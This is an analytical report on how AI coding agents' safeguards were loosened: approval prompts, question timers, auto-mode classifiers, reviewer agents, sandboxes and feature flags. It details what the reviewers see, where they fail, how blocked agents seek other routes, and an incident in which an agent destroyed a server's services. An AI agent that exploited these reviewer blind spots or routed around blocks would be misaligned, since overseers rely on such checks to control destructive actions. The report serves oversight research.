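The risk was real, but nocode.tech describes no case in which the timer led to a destroyed database or a mistaken deployment. Most of the complaints on Hacker News were about lost control and wasted work. One commenter warned that the agent could edit uncommitted files, which can be hard to recover.

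Users relied on the question tool as a safeguard, even though nobody had designated it as one. One commenter had deliberately built points into automated workflows where a person had to answer. Another pointed to Superpowers, a popular plugin that begins by asking the user many questions about what to build. A third saw the questions as a last defence against injected instructions, because they gave the user the final say. Programmers call this pattern Hyrum's law: with enough users, every observable behaviour of a system will have somebody depending on it. This makes it hard for a vendor to know which changes affect safety, and a developer who thinks of a question as a convenience has no reason to submit a change to it for security review.

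Some commenters thought users should not have relied on the questions. One argued that limits on an agent have to come from outside it, since a question appears only if the model decides to ask. That is good advice, because a model misled by an injected instruction may never ask. Still, an unreliable check can prevent some mistakes, and users with no other check were worse off without it.

Even without a timer, Anthropic can reduce the number of questions Claude asks. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", although Claude still asks when the user's prompt or a skill explicitly relies on questions. Auto mode became the default for many users in August. Those users probably see fewer questions than they did in Manual mode, and people who rely on questions as a check may not realize that the permission mode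 changed how often Claude asks.

Thariq was trying to solve a real problem. Even Alders described leaving the agent with a project that should have taken hours and coming back to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question. Another user runs sessions lasting one to five days. A few commenters defended the timer as a default, arguing that models are good enough to pick an option and that the user can correct them afterwards.

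But sixty seconds is very short. One person looked up the answer in documentation on a second monitor and turned back to find that the agent had already continued without a reply. A longer wait would have helped, but it would still have treated all questions alike. Another commenter noted that the tool covers authorisation, missing information and preferences, which should not share one timeout. If the model guesses wrong about the colour of a button, the user can change it later, but a wrong guess about permission to delete data may be irreversible.

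Anthropic corrected the default quickly, but the correction depended on users noticing the behaviour, which the on-screen countdown made visible. An optional timer needs code, and many users wanted the option, so nocode.tech's objection that the timer's code was still in version 2.1.211 is weak. An entry in Anthropic's changelog from 9 November is a better reason for concern. In scripted sessions and those run by other programs, Anthropic began to refuse permission answers that set "the undocumented `afkTimeoutMs` input field" of AskUserQuestion. The field's name suggests that it controlled the same timer, so an undocumented way of setting the timer may have survived for four months after the reversal.

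### Similar failures in Cursor and Codex

The code editor Cursor had a similar fault, but by accident. Its agent also has a tool for asking questions, and the user can skip them. DevinBaillie's *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (2026), a bug report on Cursor's forum about a version from April, describes questions that ended without any action by the user. The agent then received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". A real skip produced the same text, so the agent could not tell whether the user had skipped the questions.

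DevinBaillie ran eight tests over about 15 hours and left every question unanswered. All eight ended in an automatic skip, after anything from 18 minutes to 3 hours and 17 minutes. An earlier question had lasted only about 44 seconds. Neither the number and length of the questions nor whether anyone was using the computer explained the differences. At least one skip happened while DevinBaillie was typing an answer, which never reached the agent.

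Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and traced it to dropped network connections. If a connection closed after sitting idle for too long, the editor treated the pending question as having an empty answer, which it then turned into the skip message. The code for reviewing terminal commands and file edits checked for a closed connection, but the code for questions did not. Cursor had evidently built the question tool with less care than its approval prompts, which fits the pattern in Claude Code of not treating questions as a safeguard.

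Claude Code's message at least accurately stated that nobody had answered, so a cautious model could choose the safest option or put off anything irreversible. In Cursor, the model received false evidence that the user had decided to let it continue. Anyone who later read the transcript to find out what went wrong would also have seen a decision the user never made.

Cursor's staff had trouble working out which installations still had the fault that made the agent skip its own questions. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* (2026), a thread about a build from 15 June, a staff member said that recent builds no longer skipped questions automatically and that the user's build should already include the change. The user tested three situations, including one with half-typed text in the answer box, and the agent skipped the question each time. The staff member concluded that either the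 change had not reached that build or something was overriding it. Staff later told DevinBaillie that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting for a reply, even if the connection drops. Cursor could not have warned users about the original fault in a changelog, because it didn't know about it.

Codex also had a timer, and one commenter replying to Thariq claimed that OpenAI was "standing firm" against letting users disable it, citing issue 28969 in OpenAI's repository. The evidence supports a narrower claim. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, reports that as of 31 July the issue tracker still had an open request for a setting to turn the timer off. An open request is not a refusal, although it does mean that users had no simple switch. (Mercer is a pen name used by staff at Aident, which sells tools for connecting agents to other software.)

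The timer in Codex depends partly on the model. When the model sends the user a question, it can include an optional field, `autoResolutionMs`, that sets how many milliseconds must pass before the program may settle the question without the user. Mercer suggests giving the model a standing instruction not to use the field. This worked for some users, but others still saw a countdown. A hook, a small script that Codex runs before a tool call, is more reliable. It deletes the field before the program reads it. Users can remove the timer only with a workaround, which they have to test again after updates.

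The model chooses whether to set a time limit, so a new model could set limits more or less often even if OpenAI left the Codex program unchanged. Comparing two versions of the program would not reveal this change.

OpenAI has since changed how questions work. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, September 2026) describes asynchronous questions, where the program delivers the user's answer to a request that is still pending. It also gives a configuration key that removes the question tool, but this is a poor way to avoid the timer because, as Mercer warns, Codex may then guess without asking.

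### Changes that need no new release

Alders could reconstruct the timer because Anthropic had shipped its code to users' machines, where anyone can compare one version with the next. When a company changes a default through a feature flag, outsiders have less to compare because the installed program stays the same.

According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code may not have fetched its flags yet in the first session after an installation or upgrade. That session can start in Manual permission mode on a subscription that normally starts in auto mode. The program fetches the flags while the session runs, so the next one starts in auto. A tester who opens each release only once on a clean machine could therefore record Manual as the default, even though users on that subscription get auto from the second session onwards.

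A vendor can also use flags to give a new default to some users before others. In the July release notes that omitted the timer, Anthropic announced that subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task, now run in the background by default, and added that this was "previously a gradual rollout". Some users therefore had the new default before that entry appeared. Gradual rollouts have a good safety rationale, because a fault reaches fewer people before the vendor finds it. But they also mean that the date in a changelog may not be when a particular user's protection changed.

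Privacy settings can affect permissions too. Claude Code stops fetching flags if the user turns off telemetry, the usage reports that the program sends to Anthropic. Anthropic says that Pro, Max and Team users then lose some features, including starting in auto mode by default. Scripted runs without flags could at one time start in auto mode. Turning off telemetry could therefore give a user more approval prompts in the terminal while letting their scripts run under classifier review, though the word "telemetry" suggests neither effect.

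Anthropic ended that mismatch on 16 October and listed the change. Ten days later, it changed the VS Code extension to turn off Claude Code's telemetry whenever the editor's telemetry setting is off. According to the changelog, these sessions fetch no feature flags. A privacy setting a developer chose in the editor, perhaps years earlier, can now determine which of Anthropic's flags apply to the agent.

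Many things can change a user's protection, so the user may not know why it changed. In July, before auto mode became the default, one person wrote in the discussion with Thariq that auto mode was on and approving shell commands, although they had never chosen it. A flag may have turned it on, or the person may have pressed Shift+Tab by accident, which can switch to auto mode without confirmation, according to Anthropic's documentation. The same person reported that Claude Code had treated a mouse click, meant only to bring the terminal window forward, as an approval. Others said they had selected answers by clicking accidentally. If those reports are right, a change to the interface had weakened approval prompts without altering any permission setting.

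A safeguard can also weaken when a user resumes an old session after the program's defaults have changed. Suppose a developer starts a Codex session on Monday with a read-only sandbox and resumes it on Thursday. Before OpenAI's August fix, Codex could apply Thursday's defaults instead of Monday's restrictions, which might let the agent write to the project folder. The developer could easily assume that the old limits still applied, because the old conversation would be on the screen.

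Software can be made safer by having it give up permissions when it can't preserve restrictions. Anthropic began doing this on 6 November for cloud sessions that move from one machine to another. If Claude Code can't carry over all of a session's deny and ask rules, it now drops the session's allow rules as well, so the user may have to approve some actions again.

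## Why is there pressure to loosen the defaults?

Most of the pressure comes from the number of approval prompts. They interrupt people who run agents on long tasks, rarely stop an action, and hinder the unattended runs that vendors want to sell. Vendors give these reasons openly, but there is much less evidence that people who had kept the default prompts wanted them removed.

### What the usage figures count

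According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. In August Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. If Anthropic measured both the same way, the refusal rate fell by more than half in five months. Users may have become less careful, or better models may have made fewer foolish requests.

Amazon's coding agent Kiro has almost the same rate. *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) analysed a week of interactive sessions in the command-line version. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8 percent of tool calls, and users approved 97.1 percent of the requests. For every 1,000 tool calls, users therefore saw 158 prompts and refused four or five.

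Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many users are "clicking through reflexively". But users who read every prompt would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only that one would approve 99.9 percent, which is more than real users do. Most real refusals would then have other causes, such as a useless command or a task the agent misunderstood.

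A trial inside Amazon supports this caution. Kiro's new feature has a model review any action that the user's rules don't cover. Over a week, the model let about 97 percent of those actions run, passed about 2 percent to the user and blocked under 1 percent. The model examined each action and still approved about the same share as the users in the earlier sample, who may not have been reading, although the two sets of actions were different.

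Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse some things. But users have many more reasons to reject a plan. A developer may reject one because it uses the wrong library, without thinking it dangerous. To find out whether users approve requests because they aren't paying attention or because the requests are harmless, researchers have to show them dangerous commands and count how many they catch. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands.

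Users' own settings are better evidence that people want fewer prompts, because changing a setting is deliberate. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says "5% allow any shell command outright" and another 43 percent have rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Nearly everyone with a rule has a very broad one under the first reading, while a little under a quarter of all users have one under the second.

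The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. An allow rule stays in force until the user deletes it, so the share tends to rise as users gain experience, even if they aren't becoming more careless. The growth can't continue at that pace, since every user would have a rule within a year.

Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That group includes both people who clicked once, months ago, and people who always use bypass mode. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, while 13.4 percent of Kiro sessions started with its equivalent, `trust-all-tools`. These two figures count sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for many of them. Some of the sessions probably ran on disposable virtual machines, where a bad command can do little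 damage.

Anthropic's usage figures show that many users had already turned off some or all of their permission prompts, but 38 percent had neither used bypass mode nor clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some of that 38 percent may have relied on the prompts, while others may have approved every one without reading it. The figures don't show how many did each.

Kiro's maintainers saw nearly the same approval rate but released their model review on 10 November 2026 with the feature off by default. They may have had practical reasons, because Kiro charges for the reviews and offers them only to paid users in two regions, whereas Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for its classifier when it announced the new default. Still, a vendor that finds a 97 percent approval rate can offer a looser mode without making it the default.

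### Who asks for fewer prompts

Giri and Raina cite GitHub issues 10364 and 9732 as part of the reason for Kiro's new feature. One user wrote that constant approvals during large code changes, dependency setup and debugging kill "momentum". Another praised Kiro but was "really tired of approving every single request". Both complain about how often Kiro asks for approval, but in the passages Giri and Raina quote, neither asks to change what happens on a fresh installation.

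Users of other products make the same complaint, and some report the prompts as bugs. In *Agent Requires Constant Approval*, a Cursor customer reported that the agent asked before every action "despite being a paid Pro customer". In *New Version 3.14.7 , why so many confirmation?*, a thread about a July 2026 build, a user made the narrower complaint that work on files inside the current project should not need confirmation. A sandbox with a writable workspace can meet that request without giving the agent access to everything else.

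Threads about Google's coding editor Antigravity are easy to misread as requests for looser defaults. Several report that a setting called "Always run" did not work. In *Always Run doesn't always run*, a user had turned off every available protection and still got prompts. These users had already chosen a looser mode and wanted Google to make it work, which is different from wanting Google to loosen the default for everybody. Others did ask for new options. *Zero-Approval "Fast Mode" for Iterative Agent* requests a fully automatic mode for fixing compiler errors, a task in which the agent runs the same harmless check repeatedly.

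Some Antigravity users found their own ways around the confirmation prompts. *Any horizon for the always run/always accept bug fix?* describes one user's extensions that accept prompts automatically but tended to break whenever Google updated the editor. In *True YOLO Mode*, a request to bypass all confirmations, a volunteer named Kanezal offered a patch that modifies the editor. Google's staff thanked Kanezal for the "community solution". A developer who installs such a patch loses the prompts and also has to trust a stranger's code, so a product that is too strict can leave some users less safe than if it had an official switch to turn the prompts off.

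People sometimes ask for stricter defaults. In *CLI*, an issue about Codex version 0.157.0, Yihua-Liu-1997 asked OpenAI to start a self-updating background program only if the user opts in, or at least to ask once first. The 60-second timer in Claude Code also drew a large protest, but it had a visible countdown. A missing prompt is much harder to notice, as when OpenClaw stopped asking before running host commands.

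Other complaints come only after something has gone wrong. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger reported in November losses of more than $10,000 after using Codex 0.166.0. Systemd is the program that starts and manages most services on a Linux machine. Codex users can turn off both the prompts and the sandbox, so the case counts against the default only if lasertiger was using it.

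The people who post in these threads are probably not typical users. They know where the project keeps its issues, use the agent enough to be annoyed, and expect to benefit from the change. Users who find the prompts useful have little reason to post. The customers whose data sits in a developer's database are also unlikely to post, though they may suffer most from a bad command. A maintainer who counts threads will therefore tend to overestimate how many people want a looser default. This is an inference from who has a reason to post, since none of these vendors has published a comparison between people who post and people who don't.

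Maintainers can also refuse to loosen a default. According to a reply in the Qoder forum thread *How to make Qoder Auto approve all the command*, the coding agent did not support running every command automatically "because it is unsafe". Another user in the thread complained that the prompts had become extremely frustrating.

### How users decide what to approve

Researchers who approach users directly hear from people who would never open an issue. Three studies from 2026 asked people about permission decisions or watched them make those decisions. Together, the studies suggest that many users pay too little attention to prompts but still want limits on what an agent can do.

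For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true level of care is probably lower.

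How carefully the survey respondents check a request depends heavily on what it is. 76.6 percent check more carefully when the agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all are more willing to allow read-only access. More than half would never give an agent root access (full control of the machine), and 61.7 percent would never let it see sensitive data. 22.4 percent refuse blanket permissions and want the agent to ask each time.

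The interviews show how these preferences give way during a working day. One participant started out worried about permissions but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained about having to click every ten seconds. A third, with three hours left before a deadline, would test the result and ship it without reading anything. So some of the pressure comes from employers and deadlines rather than from the agent.

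Salerno and colleagues conclude that vendors should not treat repeated approval as proof of what users want, because users may approve requests when they are tired or facing a deadline. This weakens the argument from approval rates and "don't ask again" clicks. A developer who clicks that button at six in the evening has made a real choice, but might not make the same choice for every later session in the project. However, the participants volunteered through professional contacts and online forums, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

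In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. They recruited through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, and discarded almost two thirds of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too fast. 64 percent of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for any single type was much smaller, from 21 percent for reading secrets to 36 percent for reaching the internet or outside tools. Most of these users therefore skipped close review for some types of action but not all.

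The researchers expected that people who check an agent's code carefully might also check its actions, but they found no clear difference. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what a change adds and removes, less often approved destructive commands, access to secrets or personal data, or changes to production settings without close review.

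Among people aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved six of the seven types with less scrutiny than other developers. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also see more prompts, in ways the adjustment missed. Still, these results give little reason to expect that publicity about accidents will make people read prompts.

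Both surveys suggest that developers would accept other protections in place of the prompts. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 percent were more likely to grant a permission in an isolated environment, and 56.1 percent wanted finer controls. Wanting fewer interruptions is therefore often compatible with wanting firm limits, which a sandbox can provide. In its March account, Anthropic objects to relying on a sandbox because it needs a lot of maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

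People outside software may want something different again. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

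Participants in the third group could have removed most of their prompts in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. They then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions that the assistant asked about. As the table shows, they blocked less than the other groups.

| Group | Average prompts per person | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
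| Model passes some actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User writes rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The gap between the first and third groups remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the gap between the second and third did not. Some of the approvals were also sensible. Every participant in the third group who was prompted about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved it, although nobody had requested the call.

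The experiment is evidence against assuming that everyone who uses an agent wants what tired programmers want. It doesn't show that ordinary users would want prompts forever, because the whole task took a few minutes, and 18 questions about money and private messages are far easier to tolerate than hundreds about test commands. It also doesn't support the idea that people pay more attention to each prompt when they get fewer, though Yan compared whole designs and did not test that idea separately.

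All of this evidence comes from people using the prompts that vendors gave them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the design of agents damages human oversight. Vendors ask users to review and double-check but provide almost none of the tools for doing it well, and long use of automation wears down the skills that review requires. On this view, a vendor that cites careless approvals as a reason to remove prompts helped cause the carelessness. Their position paper does not measure how much of the carelessness this explains. The result on diffs is consistent with their explanation, since a diff gives a developer something concrete to check.

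### What vendors gain from longer runs

Vendors say they want agents to work for longer without a person. When it introduced auto mode in March, Anthropic called per-action approval "a safe default" but objected that it prevents people from starting a large task and walking away. In August it added that auto mode makes models built for long-running work, such as Claude Opus 5, more practical to leave alone for hours. Vendors that have spent heavily on such models have an obvious interest in removing prompts that interrupt their work.

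Anthropic supports the change with two figures about productivity. Users of auto mode on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests. The people who chose auto mode early may already have been the most active users, so the mode may not have caused the whole difference. A count of pull requests also leaves out their size and quality. The second figure, from Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), is that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Removing prompts necessarily lengthens the gaps between them, so this figure almost restates the change. It does not measure how much useful work Claude does in the gaps.

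Vorwerck's article is good evidence that some demand came from outside Anthropic, although it is marketing and Anthropic chose the customers in it. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had begun building a similar system. It sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine 90 percent and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack. Zhou later left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Nuro's engineers hated monitoring permission prompts, but the company didn't allow them to skip permissions altogether because it considered that too dangerous.

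The customers in the article also keep some of the old protections. Zhou goes back to approving actions by hand when Claude reviews another person's code. Chad Kunsman, at the payroll company Gusto, checks each tool call by hand in sessions that touch production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These experienced staff know which settings to change, but a new user who starts in the same mode may not know that such exceptions are advisable, and so would work without them.

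OpenAI gives security as a reason for wanting fewer prompts. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) introduced a reviewing model for Codex in April. They argued that restrictions harm security because users switch to full access when prompts frustrate them or, as often happens, make long background sessions impossible. Giri and Raina make the same argument about `trust-all-tools`, and Anthropic reports that permission fatigue had been pushing Gusto's engineers towards bypassing checks entirely.

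This reasoning is plausible, and the bypass figures show that many people do turn off the prompts. But it depends on a reviewed mode drawing people back from having no protection. If that happens, the share of sessions in bypass mode should fall after the vendor introduces the reviewed mode, and no published data yet confirms such a fall. Anthropic's 25 percent figure predates the new default and comes with no later figure for comparison. The argument is also stronger for offering a reviewed mode than for making it the default, because people who were going to turn off their prompts can find the new option in a menu.

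In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a large improvement for people who were bypassing permissions, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved each action by hand. It wrote that auto mode was meant for the first group and for tasks where the approvals weren't worth the trouble. By August, Anthropic had more tests and a stronger classifier, and it compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. A vendor that uses the average user as its baseline can improve safety overall and still make its most careful users less safe.

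Competitive pressure is harder to demonstrate. Users do compare products. *Always Run doesn't always run* calls Codex and Claude "10x better" than Antigravity because they could work alone for hours, and the request for a "Fast Mode" cites the Autopilot mode in Microsoft's editor VS Code. Vendors have also converged on similar products. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* told customers that they could let the agent "run longer with fewer interruptions". In October, GitHub (2026) released assisted permissions for Copilot, in which a model approves requests that are clearly safe and sends the rest to the user. Kiro followed with a similar feature two weeks later.

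This pattern fits imitation, but it also fits several companies independently solving the same problem once models became good enough to review actions. None of these vendors names a rival's looser default as the reason for its own. Copilot and Kiro users have to select the new mode themselves, and the reviewing model in Codex is off by default, so Anthropic's decision to change the starting mode has not forced everyone else to do the same. Pressure to match a competitor's features is quite visible, but it is still an inference that this pressure extends to defaults.

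Anthropic first gave the new default to subscribers, who pay a fixed fee with usage limits, while API customers, who pay for each unit of use, stayed on the old one. This order doesn't fit well with the idea that vendors loosen defaults to sell more computing, even though an agent that never stops uses more of it. Longer runs could still push subscribers towards more expensive plans, but Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason.

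### What theories of drift predict

Older research on accidents and security contains three explanations for why protections weaken when nobody intends harm. They lead to different predictions about software releases, and each only partly fits the record from the past year.

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) describes how organisations drift towards accidents. Workers have some freedom in how they do a job, within limits set by cost, workload and safety. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for ways to reduce effort. Both pressures move daily practice away from the cost and workload limits and towards the safety limit, which people usually can't see until they cross it. Extra layers of defence can make this worse, because someone who weakens one layer sees no immediate effect while the others still hold.

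Rasmussen's theory predicts many small loosenings in agent software, mostly in protections that take effort or slow down work. The approval prompts fit this prediction well. Wu and colleagues found that 63 percent of developers rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, which is the kind of pressure Rasmussen had in mind. The tightening of plugin checks and trust rules also fits, provided that those protections add little work or delay for most users. Codex's network block fits less well, because OpenAI has kept it as the default since at least September 2025 even though it interrupts ordinary work, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. This doesn't refute the theory, since Rasmussen allowed for opposing pressure from safety campaigns. But the theory can't predict which defaults will be loosened unless someone measures the strength of each pressure.

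In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan (not the Vaughan who writes about Codex) attributed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to the "normalization of deviance". Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. Each time the shuttle then returned safely, the damage seemed more normal, so the group came to accept more risk without anyone deciding to break a rule.

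If her account is right, a vendor will treat uneventful use as proof of safety and use each loosening as the starting point for the next. There are traces of this at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic released the 60-second timer after good feedback from inside the company. OpenAI reported that the reviewed mode accounted for a growing majority of its internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process), and that this gave it "increasing confidence" in a wider release. Growing use suggests that employees like the mode, but it is weak evidence that the mode is safe.

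The comparison with Challenger is otherwise loose. Both companies tested their reviewers on dangerous actions before widening access, so they did not rely only on the absence of accidents. Diane Vaughan's theory also requires a group to see warning signs and explain them away. Showing that this happened when a default changed would require the vendor's internal discussions, and release notes contain almost none of these. The theory may better describe individual users, such as the interviewee who stopped worrying after a run of harmless requests, although Vaughan developed it to explain organisations.

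The computer scientist Cormac Herley offered an economic explanation in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). Herley argued that users are often being reasonable when they ignore security advice, because following it takes everyone time every day while the harm it prevents reaches only a few. By Herley's estimate, if American internet users each spent a minute a day checking web addresses for fraud, the time would be worth about a hundred times as much as the money lost to that fraud.

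The same calculation works for an approval prompt. Reading it is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is dangerous, *q* is the chance that a careful reader notices, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead and *c* is the cost of reading. Suppose a developer's time costs $60 an hour and a prompt takes ten seconds to read, so that *c* is about 17 cents. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the reader would notice half of those, reading pays only when the average loss exceeds about $3,300. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sensible person might skim requests to run a test and stop to read one that touches a production database.

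Herley's theory fits the studies of users best. People check deletions more carefully than read operations, and knowing about incidents doesn't make them read prompts more, as one would expect if they already thought it wasn't worth the effort. The theory can even explain the behavior of developers of safety-critical systems, if the loss would fall mostly on other people. The person who skips the prompt saves ten seconds, but the damage may fall on an employer or a patient. Skipping it can therefore be rational for the user but bad overall, which is one reason a company might not want to leave the decision to the user.

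If Herley is right, vendors will come under pressure to drop prompts with a low expected benefit, and they could drop many of these with little loss of safety. His argument doesn't justify dropping prompts where *p* or *L* is high. Codex's current recommended settings roughly match this distinction, since the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks before leaving it. By contrast, OpenClaw's April release removed the default prompts for host commands in general, regardless of what a command could destroy.

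## Is a default weaker when a model replaces the approval prompt?

Whether the default is weaker depends mostly on how carefully the user was reading the prompts. In Anthropic's main experiment, people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, while the classifier blocked most of the same commands. Someone who clicks through prompts is therefore probably safer in auto mode, but someone who reads every command may lose protection. The answer also depends on what happens to a command that nobody reviews or that the reviewer wrongly allows. Codex, unlike Claude Code, runs commands in a sandbox by default.

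### How Claude Code reviews an action

In auto mode, Claude Code puts each action through a fixed series of checks and stops at the first one that applies. With some exceptions left out, Anthropic gives this order in its documentation from November 2026:

1. The user's own deny, ask and narrow allow rules come first.
2. Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory without any review, apart from edits to certain protected files.
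3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the task.

The classifier works in two stages, which Anthropic described in March. A model instructed to block when in doubt first gives a quick yes or no. It reasons at length and decides again only if it flagged the action. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations, so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and tool output, where injected instructions usually arrive. A separate filter scans tool output and warns Claude about anything suspicious.

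Without this material, if a user writes "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the job ID or guessed it.

By default the classifier blocks many actions, including production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, force pushes and sending sensitive data to outside addresses. The user can clear some of these blocks in the conversation, but only by being specific. A message allowing a force push has to name the branch, so "You can force-push" is not enough.

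Anthropic can change this list without changing the permission mode. In March the classifier blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch because they bypass review by colleagues, but by November it allowed them. In the same period Anthropic added many new blocks, such as one on requests for a cloud machine's own credentials. A tester who recorded only which mode a session starts in would miss these changes.

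After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, but a scripted run may have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocks. According to the November documentation, Claude now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This gives an agent pursuing something harmful more attempts. Claude Code is stricter when a verdict is missing. If the server reviews a session's actions but returns no verdict on one, Claude Code denies that action, and it can stop the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

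A command that the classifier allows runs with the user's full access, unless the user has turned on the sandbox. Anthropic leaves that to the user, who can turn it on by typing `/sandbox`. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can make this an error instead.

### How Codex reviews a request

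OpenAI's equivalent is a reviewing agent that Codex users have to select. *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Codex keeps the same sandbox, with writes confined to the workspace and the network off by default, and the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise go to a person. For example, the reviewer checks a `git push`, but a test that stays inside the workspace runs without review.

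OpenAI's reviewer receives a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and tool calls with their output, much of which Anthropic removes for its own classifier. The reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does. The fuller transcript should help it work out what an action will do, but also exposes it to any injected instructions the transcript contains. When Anthropic tried adding Claude's messages and the tool output, its classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), a short account of tests on Anthropic's classifier, treats what a reviewer should see as an open question.

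If the reviewer denies a request, OpenAI's Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to seek the same result through a workaround. Codex aborts the turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still deny it. Codex treats timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

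In an example that Trębacz and colleagues give from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Compared with a product that asks about every action, the sandbox removed most of the questions (9,280), and the reviewer removed 717.

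A mistaken approval can be equally serious in either product, because Codex also runs approved commands outside the sandbox. But far fewer actions in Codex depend on the reviewer's judgment. OpenAI's design is weak inside the sandbox, where the agent can delete uncommitted project files without review. Claude Code's classifier has a rule against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

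### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic based its August decision largely on an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor. The testers knew the experiment only as a coding study and worked in an environment built for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt would not have run anything dangerous.

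The testers refused 143 commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89.0 percent) of the same set. Anthropic also reported that the testers approved 800 commands that the classifier blocked, and refused six that it allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
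| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If Claude Code had used both checks and stopped every command that either one flagged, it would have stopped 943 of the commands in the table (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6 percent. Adding the tester to the classifier therefore raises detection by only 0.6 percentage points, and requires all the time spent on prompts.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 17 if they had been as good at spotting these as they were at spotting the rest. They probably noticed mainly the most obvious dangers, which the classifier also caught. A more attentive person who caught half of the 116 would raise the combined rate to 94.5 percent.

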